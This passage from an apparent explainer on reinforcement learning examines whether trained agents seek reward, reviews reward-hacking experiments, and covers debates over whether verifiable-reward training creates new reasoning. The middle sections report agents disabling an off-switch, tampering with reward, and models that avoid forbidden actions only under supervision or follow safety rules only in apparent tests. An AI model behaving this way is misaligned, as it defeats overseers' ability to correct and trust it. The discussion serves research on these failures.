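J is the expected return, and ∇J is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises J fastest. On the right, Gₜ is the return from step t onward and b is a baseline, such as the usual return. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in weights that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. Training estimates the average from a sample of episodes. An action becomes more likely if the return that followed it was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. An action that doesn't occur in the sample contributes no term.

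Suppose the robot that earns 8 points by cleaning and 10 by covering its camera starts out covering the camera by accident in one shift out of 1,000. A single adjustable number θ determines the probability of covering, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and the baseline is 8. A shift of cleaning earns exactly the baseline, so it doesn't change θ. As calculated at the start, 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, of training runs with 500 shifts contain no accident, so in those runs the robot ends training exactly as it began.

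In the other 39 percent of robots, each accident raises θ by 2(1 − p) times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the first accident raises the probability that the robot covers its camera from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, the second to 5 percent and the third to 26 percent. Soon afterward it does so in nearly every shift. Both groups have the same reward function and the same optimal policy.

Turner's argument is therefore strong for routes that are hard to stumble on. If tampering takes five steps in a row, each of which happens by accident once in 1,000 tries, all five happen together once in 10¹⁵ episodes, and a run of a billion episodes will almost certainly miss them. But the argument is weak for easy routes like the covered camera, which a run ten times as long would almost certainly find. Turner responds that engineers should keep the button away from the agent until it can foresee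 the effects of pressing it. He thinks an agent that wants to put away trash would then decline to press it, because it would predict that doing so would change it into an agent that wants something else.

### Can an agent choose reward on purpose?

The calculation treats tampering as an accident, but a system that understands its situation might work out that tampering would increase its reward and do it deliberately. Paul Christiano, who had led the robot-hand experiment, argued in a comment on the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favor this way of choosing, even if the system never tries anything exotic.

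Christiano's reply depends on reward and the task differing often. Suppose people rate a chat assistant's answers and slightly prefer confident ones. An assistant that considers what the rater will like can get slightly higher ratings on nearly every question than one that considers only what is true. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave human feedback as a case where Turner's account is less plausible for this reason. If reward and the task differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward, few training episodes would distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing the task, and Turner's account is more plausible.

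Steven Byrnes took a position between the two, writing in the same discussion that after its first few successes an agent could come to want the task, the reward, or both, and that it is difficult to predict which. If it mainly wants the task and already understands its own training, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Turner illustrated this with an agent trained to get raspberries that refuses to fetch a far more rewarding blueberry, because the reward would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, found this odd. He argued that an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that a planner built to maximize predicted reward would take the blueberry.

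Cannell's objection concerns *model-based* agents, which predict the results of possible actions, including rewards, and choose the plan that looks best. Such an agent can take a route to reward it has never tried. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned that dark pictures show no dirt could predict that covering its lens will score well. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without using a model to plan.

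Later critics argued that even this narrower claim is too broad, because model-free training can produce a system that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever occasionally changes. A simple network with no memory learns to pull whichever lever was rewarded in training, and keeps pulling it after a change until further training corrects it. A network that sees its recent rewards can learn to switch levers after a few pulls without reward, even though its weights no longer change. This is called *meta-learning*, because the trained policy does some learning of its own. The second network is reward-seeking in the sense used here, because its behavior depends on evidence about what is rewarded. But it won't necessarily tamper with its reward, since it may never have learned anything about where rewards come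 from.

Cohen makes a similar argument about an agent that keeps meeting new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, the agent has to use its early rewards to work out what produces reward, then do more of that. Cohen argues that no agent could excel at this without trying to get reward, so an agent that excels in many settings must at least be able to try, and would discover that trying works elsewhere too. Cohen seems right about the ability, but the step from seeking success in a game to tampering with the score is weaker. A human player also uses the score to learn what counts as success, but many players wouldn't want a high score that they got by editing a file.

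Both sides draw on the fact that people rarely give up everything for drugs or pleasure. Turner sees this as a sign that reward-trained agents end up valuing other things. Christiano and Cohen reply that reward is only one influence on human motives, and Cohen points to inborn instincts as another. The comparison is too uncertain to settle much about neural networks. Later sections cover Turner's 2025 reassessment of his argument and the criteria he has proposed for resolving the dispute.

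### Small worlds with an open route

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents simple tests in which unsafe behavior earns reward. An agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, loses a point per step, and in several of the tests gains 50 points for reaching a goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers want.

In the off-switch test, the agent must pass through a cell that has a 50 percent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. Suppose the direct path takes 7 steps and the detour to the button adds 6. An agent on the direct path scores 43 if it isn't stopped and −100 if it is stuck until the episode ends at 100 steps, for an average of −28.5. An agent that presses the button first scores 37 every time. The optimal policy therefore presses the button,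 although the designers want the agent to ignore it.

Another test randomly includes or omits a supervisor. The shortest route to the goal crosses a certain cell, but the agent is punished for crossing it only when the supervisor is present. The best policy for the visible reward avoids the cell when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C (a policy-gradient method) and Rainbow (a descendant of Q-learning). With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score in tests where the two scores differ. The researchers had expected this, because nothing in either algorithm would make it pursue a hidden score. The limit prediction worked here under conditions that suit it, since even random wandering will find most of the routes to reward on a tiny grid with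 four possible moves.

REALab, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2020, tested tampering in a simulated three-dimensional world. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, feedback passes through movable blocks in the agent's world, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. Standard reinforcement learning agents learned to tamper. This result counts against a broad reading of Turner's argument, on which trained agents would not tamper with their reward signal. It is consistent with his account of how training works, because an agent could move the blocks by accident early in training.

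### Language models in the same worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the scoring. In the tomato-watering task, the agent is supposed to water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the average scores of models that were not trained on the tasks.

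| Model | Tomatoes, visible | Tomatoes, hidden | Off-switch, visible | Off-switch, hidden | Boat race, visible | Boat race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 | −46.6 | −45.9 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 | −33.4 | −17.8 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 | −8.9 | 30.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

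GPT-5-mini's tomatoes looked much better watered than they were, which is consistent with some use of the bucket. But it earned only about 13 visible points out of an estimated maximum of 55, so it was far from exploiting the bucket fully. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Çağatan and Zhao took that maximum from the 2017 paper, where episodes lasted up to 100 steps, and stopped their own at 50. The task gives points at every step, so halving the episode length roughly halves the points available, and GPT-5-mini may have earned about half of them.

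In the off-switch task, pressing the button would have made about 40 visible points available, and no model came close to earning that many. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. An observer who saw only its scores might have thought it accepted the off-switch. None of these models had trained on the tasks, so their failure to press the button is little evidence of what reward would have taught them.

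Çağatan and Zhao therefore also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tasks, but not the tomato one. Before this training, the models scored near the bottom on everything and showed no comparable gap between visible and hidden reward. Training raised the visible reward and produced a gap.

In the boat race, the agent is supposed to drive around a circuit marked with arrows that give a reward when passed in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth on a single arrow. Their visible reward settled at about 22 and their hidden reward near 0 in the two larger sizes. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, in which the models settle into a locally rewarding habit and never find the better policy of completing laps. But their results suggest that the models had little visible reward left to gain. Qwen3-235B-Thinking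 completed laps, with a nearly perfect hidden score, and earned 24 visible points. If the training episodes were the same length, the trained models were already close to the best visible reward.

The results of the supervisor task also look closer to the limit prediction than Çağatan and Zhao's description suggests. They write that training never discovered the safe path, but the largest model's scores suggest that it used this path under supervision. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points. The 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. Suppose the route to the goal is worth about 40 points, and a model that crosses the forbidden cell always loses 30 hidden points. It also loses 30 visible points if the supervisor is there, which is half the time. A model that always crosses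 then averages 25 visible and 10 hidden points, which matches the 7-billion model. A model that crosses only when the supervisor is absent averages 40 and 25, which matches the 14-billion model. If so, the larger model came closer to the optimal policy by learning to avoid the forbidden cell only when supervised.

The island task is a clearer example of a model getting stuck. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and reaching either one ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. This scores better than wandering for 50 steps, which loses 50 points, but far worse than reaching the goal. In one run the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, but in other runs it did not. The visible and hidden scores are identical in this task, so the models that fell far short of the optimum were not gaming the visible score.

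Several standard remedies for poor exploration didn't help. Giving credit to individual steps led to the same behavior as before on the supervisor and island tasks. Prompts that encouraged the model to consider unexplored regions only delayed the shortcut in the supervisor task. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the unwanted behavior, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

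### The vulnerability games

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a test on language models with four training environments called "vulnerability games". Each contained a loophole that the instructions didn't tell the model to use:

- The model could earn reward by complying with safety rules only in situations that looked like tests.
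- It could copy text to raise its score on an automatic measure of quality.
- It could claim too often that its own answers were correct.
- It could change a score field that the environment had left exposed.

The models often learned to exploit these loopholes. Changing the score field is reward tampering, while copying text and overclaiming exploit the measure without altering it. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the exploitation increased, so a developer tracking only that performance could have missed it.

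The paper also found that exploits transferred to other settings in limited ways, and that other models picked them up when they trained on a capable model's output. In several cases an exploit was harder to remove when a model had learned it from reward rather than by imitation. The limited transfer counts against the idea that the training produced general reward optimizers, which would look for a loophole in every new environment. A model that had learned a separate trick for each of the four games would do well in all of them but might do nothing unusual in a fifth.

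Together with the gridworlds and REALab, these results support the prediction that agents often take a route to reward, including one that involves tampering, when it is easy to find in training and yields more reward than the intended one. This is narrower than the prediction about ideal agents. The experiments were designed to make these routes easy to find, so they don't show how often a system would find a route that takes a long and unlikely sequence of steps. A language model that understands computers could make that sequence much more likely than chance, so the argument about deliberate choice matters more for such models than for the 2017 agents.

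### CoinRun and the coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels and earns reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

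Someone who reasoned from the reward function would have predicted that a well-trained agent gets the coin, wherever it is. But the training rewards didn't justify extending that prediction to new coin positions. In training, "run to the right end" and "go to the coin" collected the same rewards on every level, so both policies were optimal. Return in training therefore doesn't determine which one the agent will follow once the coin moves. Running right may have been easier to learn, since it works without recognizing coins.

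The CoinRun results fit Turner's description of an agent that ends up pursuing something that accompanied reward in the past. They show that a highly rewarded agent can pass up an obvious reward right in its path, but not that agents never pursue reward itself. They don't count as a successful forecast by Turner, because they were already circulating in 2021.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the position of the coin during training. Moving it in even a few percent of the levels made the trained agents miss it much less often. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, 2 percent of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that always runs right misses half of those coins. Its average return is 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that goes to the coin. The difference is small, but the two policies no longer earn the same return, and each episode with a moved coin pushes the policy toward the coin.

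The same remedy, varied training, could backfire where an agent can tamper with its reward. Varied training separates things that used to occur together and favors policies that pursue whichever one determines the reward. In CoinRun, the reward depends on reaching the coin, which is also what the designers wanted. For a robot scored through its camera, training on cases where the picture is clean but the floor is dirty would favor policies that attend to the picture.

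## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers find new strategies or sharpen old ones?

A model that never finds the solution to a hard problem can't learn that solution from reward, just as an agent that never finds a loophole can't learn to exploit it. Mathematics and programming are good subjects for testing this because a computer can often check the answer, which makes the reward close to what the designers want.

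In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a math problem, the checker compares the answer with the known solution, and for a programming task, it runs the model's program against tests. The method became popular in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

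### The group-relative update

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and the checker gives them the rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces the return minus the baseline in the policy-gradient formula, so training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

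When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 92 percent for p = 1 percent and G = 8. A long run returns to each problem many times, so the model will probably produce a correct answer eventually if its chance is 1 percent, but almost certainly won't if its chance is one in a million.

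### Two predictions that partly agree

An optimal policy for this reward answers every solvable problem correctly every time. The definition doesn't mention the starting model, so the limit prediction is that enough training leads to the same success from any start. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, say that a weaker, directional version was widely believed at the time. It held that RLVR lets language models keep improving themselves and acquire abilities their *base models* lacked, much as AlphaZero discovered strategies through self-play. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

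The rival prediction is that RLVR only concentrates probability on answers the base model already gives. This is often called *sharpening*.

The two predictions are compatible at the endpoint. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a policy that always gives that correct answer is optimal but contains nothing new. If the base model solves each problem at least occasionally, perfect sharpening would fully satisfy the limit prediction. The predictions disagree about problems the base model almost never solves, where the group-relative update has almost no correct answers to reinforce. Self-play in Go doesn't have this difficulty because every game has a winner, even when both players are beginners.

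### How pass@k curves can cross

Researchers let a model try each problem many times to find out which ones it can solve at all. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per sample, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, a base model with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem in a test would score 1 percent at k = 1 and about 92 percent at k = 256. A trained model with a 90 percent chance on 60 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest would score 54 percent at k = 1 and about 60 percent at k = 256. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at around k = 92. A crossing like this means that training lowered the model's chance of solving some problems, because otherwise the trained model would score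 at least as well as the base model at every k.

### What Yue and colleagues measured

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The math experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The programming and visual experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

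The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained one at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained models started nearly 30 percent ahead, but the base models eventually passed them.

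The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. One 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20. The starting model also solved all but one of those 20, and that one exception could be chance.

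Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
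| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

With more training, the model steadily got better at single answers but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts, so the directional claim holds at k = 1 and fails at k = 256. But the table doesn't support the paper's claim that base models win at large k on "all benchmarks". On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, the model was still ahead of its base model at k = 256 after 150 steps, as were models trained with five other algorithms in the same comparison. The model fell behind its base model only after longer training.

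The run also ended far from the optimum. The model gave about 230 answers to each training problem over 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. By the end, it solved 42.5 percent of those problems on a single try. The base model could solve 67.2 percent of them within 256 tries, so perfect sharpening would have done much better even without new strategies. The six algorithms differed little in how far they fell short.

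Some of the loss at large k occurs because a trained model's answers are more alike, so extra tries add less. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until it matched the base model's, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some trained models are less predictable from word to word even though their final answers vary less. In their samples across benchmarks, more problems were solved only before training than only after it.

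*Distillation* trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly above its base model at every k. The network was therefore capable of more than reinforcement learning had taught it. Similarly, the Chomp programs played much better once they could learn from a solver's answers.

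### Are the base model's successes lucky guesses?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 23 percent chance of hitting the answer to a given problem in 256 tries and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. Base models don't guess uniformly, but luck could clearly raise their pass@k scores when k is large.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 24 of these 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On a filtered version of the AIME, five of the seven did, and one of the other two was ambiguous. They also point to the programming results, since a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

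Checking reasoning is difficult, however, and one of the base-model solutions they print as correct contains two mistakes. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all of four particular items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model gets the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so it is debatable whether this counts as luck.

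Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with RLVR. A smaller language model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

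The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the AIME of 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model finished training before that competition took place. Training made no difference on Minerva. It made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, another benchmark of competition problems, because the base model already solved most of those problems within a few tries.

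This is good evidence that some of the crossing on the AIME comes from flawed solutions with correct answers. But it comes from only one pair of models, and the judge may approve a trained model's reasoning more readily because it is longer and more explicit. The stricter measure was also applied only to mathematics, so it doesn't affect the programming results.

Wen and colleagues explain the improvement with a short theorem. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of answers with sound reasoning. If α is greater than β and the rewards in a group have standard deviation σ, the average advantages in a large group are

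sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the expected advantage is about 0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favors sound reasoning on average, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning. But a flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer gets the same positive advantage as a sound one, 0.82 in this example. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered many easy training problems almost perfectly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. The theorem also requires σ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover problems that no sample solves.

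Even when a model's written reasoning is correct, its answer may not depend on it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and measured how much its prediction of the final answer changed. For 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle they tested, the answer depended less on the reasoning after RLVR. On puzzles where the reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. The models were smaller than those in the AIME comparison and the tasks were different, so this result doesn't overturn that one, but better accuracy after RLVR isn't by itself evidence of better reasoning.

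### Longer training and more samples

If training is limited by how rarely the model succeeds, training longer or sampling more answers per problem should help. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 percent chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 40 percent chance.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, summarizes the results of two projects that tried these remedies on language models. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues extended training to thousands of steps and found that performance could keep improving. BroRL increased the number of answers per problem, which made training more likely to come across good strategies. ProRL supports both sides, though it is often cited as evidence for discovery. According to Wen and colleagues, its researchers detected new patterns of reasoning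 after training but also acknowledged a drop in pass@k.

Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which RLVR improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on a programming benchmark. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain that gap, although flawed tests can let a wrong program pass.

In a more direct test from their own training run, they sampled 64 answers from the base model for each of 17,000 training problems and labeled a problem "hard" if all 64 were wrong. As training went on, the model's success rate on the hard problems rose, though more slowly than on the easy ones. A model with a true success rate of a few percent can still fail 64 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of the hard problems. Others may have become solvable because of what the model learned elsewhere in training.

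The base model could already sometimes solve most of the problems that RLVR fixes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. Before training, the model got them wrong when it always chose its most likely next word. When its answers were sampled instead, it solved them on 23.5 percent of single tries, and it solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, while sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

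### Can a model learn to combine skills it already has?

It is hard to tell whether a model's strategy on a real problem is new, because nobody knows everything the base model saw in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might move every letter one place forward in the alphabet. A model that knows each function separately can turn "abc" into "cba" with f or "bcd" with g. To compute f(g("abc")), it has to apply g and then f, which gives "dcb". Yuan and colleagues report that models learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning, which they consider a new skill.

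Later studies also found that this can happen, but they differ on when. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary training problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, models trained this way did much better than models trained on single problems, with scores rising from 40 to 69 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for the 30-billion one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where a player builds an expression that equals a target. Trained models handled more numbers than in training, as well as expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions like (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) before nested ones, and remained unreliable on some nested forms, such as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)).

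Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had become good at two math skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. The training worked if the models had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the models did not improve, even though they could solve the individual parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

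The group-relative update may explain much of this disagreement. A model that almost never completes a chain gets almost no signal from chains, so small differences in its starting ability can determine whether it starts to learn. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compared two training methods with the same reward and optimal policy on chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 percent. With the other method, a warm-up on examples of combined functions brought the model to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50, using half as much training text.

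### How better steps make long chains reachable

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) proposes how sharpening could itself produce new abilities. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 30 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises the success rate per step to 70 percent, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent. Slightly more than doubling the success rate per step therefore makes the model 69 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

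To test this, they invented four systems of symbols with their own rules of calculation, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer expressions correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models also got worse at some problems while improving on average, which fits the losses that Yue and colleagues found.

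This account explains how a model can learn to solve problems it was never rewarded for solving in training. It works best when the problem makes clear which steps to take. In *OMEGA*, the model also had to work out how to combine two skills, and getting better at individual steps isn't enough for that.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

Another way to find out what training adds is to transplant parts of a trained model's behavior into its base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems. RLVR had raised the model's single-try accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

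They first tried to get the same gain by sharpening alone, using *power sampling*, which draws answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. They used the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This raised scores on MATH-500 by two to four points but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

They then ran both models side by side and compared their first choices for each *token* (a word or part of a word). Where the choices differed, they used the trained model's. Otherwise, they let the base model continue. Only about 4 percent of tokens came from the trained model.

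| Method | Correct on a single try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same beginning, base model's own first choice where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90 percent of the gain. The trained model's usual opening word alone accounted for 35 percent. The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote afterward, and its answers became almost twice as long. At k = 256, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, so it seems possible to get most of RLVR's benefit without the narrowing that comes with it.

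The failure of power sampling counts against the simplest version of sharpening, in which training just makes likely answers likelier, but not against the version in which training picks out *correct* answers that were already possible. The base model's second most likely token may have a probability of 40 percent. If a solution depends on ten such tokens, the base model will produce all ten only about once in 10,000 tries.

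This also weakens one argument for the rival prediction. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned a trained model's answers high average probability per token, and concluded that the base model could already produce those answers. But they tested only two problems, and the average can be high even if the base model is very unlikely to produce a few crucial tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability raises *perplexity*, the measure they used, by only 1.4 percent.

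### Why random rewards can help

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

Someone reasoning from optimal policies would not have predicted this improvement. If a coin flip determines the reward, every policy, even one that writes nonsense, has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. The average update to the model should also be zero, because a good answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a bad one. The reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from the training algorithm and the starting model.

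Shao and colleagues' explanation involves *clipping*, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent of the token's current probability in either direction. An update can then move a token at 2 percent up to 2.4 percent or down to 1.6 percent. A token at 90 percent can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108 percent, but the lower limit still stops its fall at 72 percent. Random pushes in both directions therefore favor tokens that were already likely. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping can amplify behavior that was already common after pretraining.

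One such behavior in this model was writing code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65 to over 90 percent under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. Changing the prompt could raise accuracy nearly as much. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 percent over its default prompt.

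The effect depended heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. The Qwen model's training data may also have included the MATH-500 test. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

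The explanation is still unsettled. The review also describes work that found the bias from clipping too small to matter and observed gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. For OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. So the large gain on MATH-500 seems specific to one model family and an old benchmark, but uninformative rewards can probably bring out existing habits more generally.

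Much of the evidence on both sides of the sharpening dispute comes from Qwen models, so these results affect how that evidence should be interpreted. A rise in a Qwen model's MATH-500 score is weak evidence that the model has learned any mathematics unless a training run with random rewards fails to produce the same rise.

### Too rare to find, or impossible?

The dispute is often about whether a solution lies outside the base model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, so every text is in the support, and the claim that training never leaves it is true but uninformative. However, sampling settings can exclude outputs. Yue and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to about 5 percent of the probability, so a solution that required one of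 those tokens couldn't appear no matter how many samples they drew.

No number of failed tries can prove that success is impossible. If k tries all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below roughly 3/k, which is 2.3 percent for 128 tries and 0.3 percent for 1,024. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as one the model is incapable of solving if it fails 128 times. But in their own five-step example, the untrained model could succeed, though rarely. It would have a 27 percent chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 92 percent chance in 1,024.

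Whether a training run can learn from a problem depends on how the problem's success rate compares with the number of answers the run samples for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR can't learn to solve problems whose success rates are too low without outside help, such as an ordering from easier to harder problems, because the problems that most need a new approach provide no signal. This is true of a problem considered alone, but practice on other problems can raise its success rate. In a chain of 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 30 to 70 percent raises the chance of completing the chain from one in 29 billion to about one in 1,250. A large training run could then sample a correct answer and reinforce it. Whether to call this sharpening or discovery is mostly a question of wording,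 since the base model could never have completed the chain in practice.

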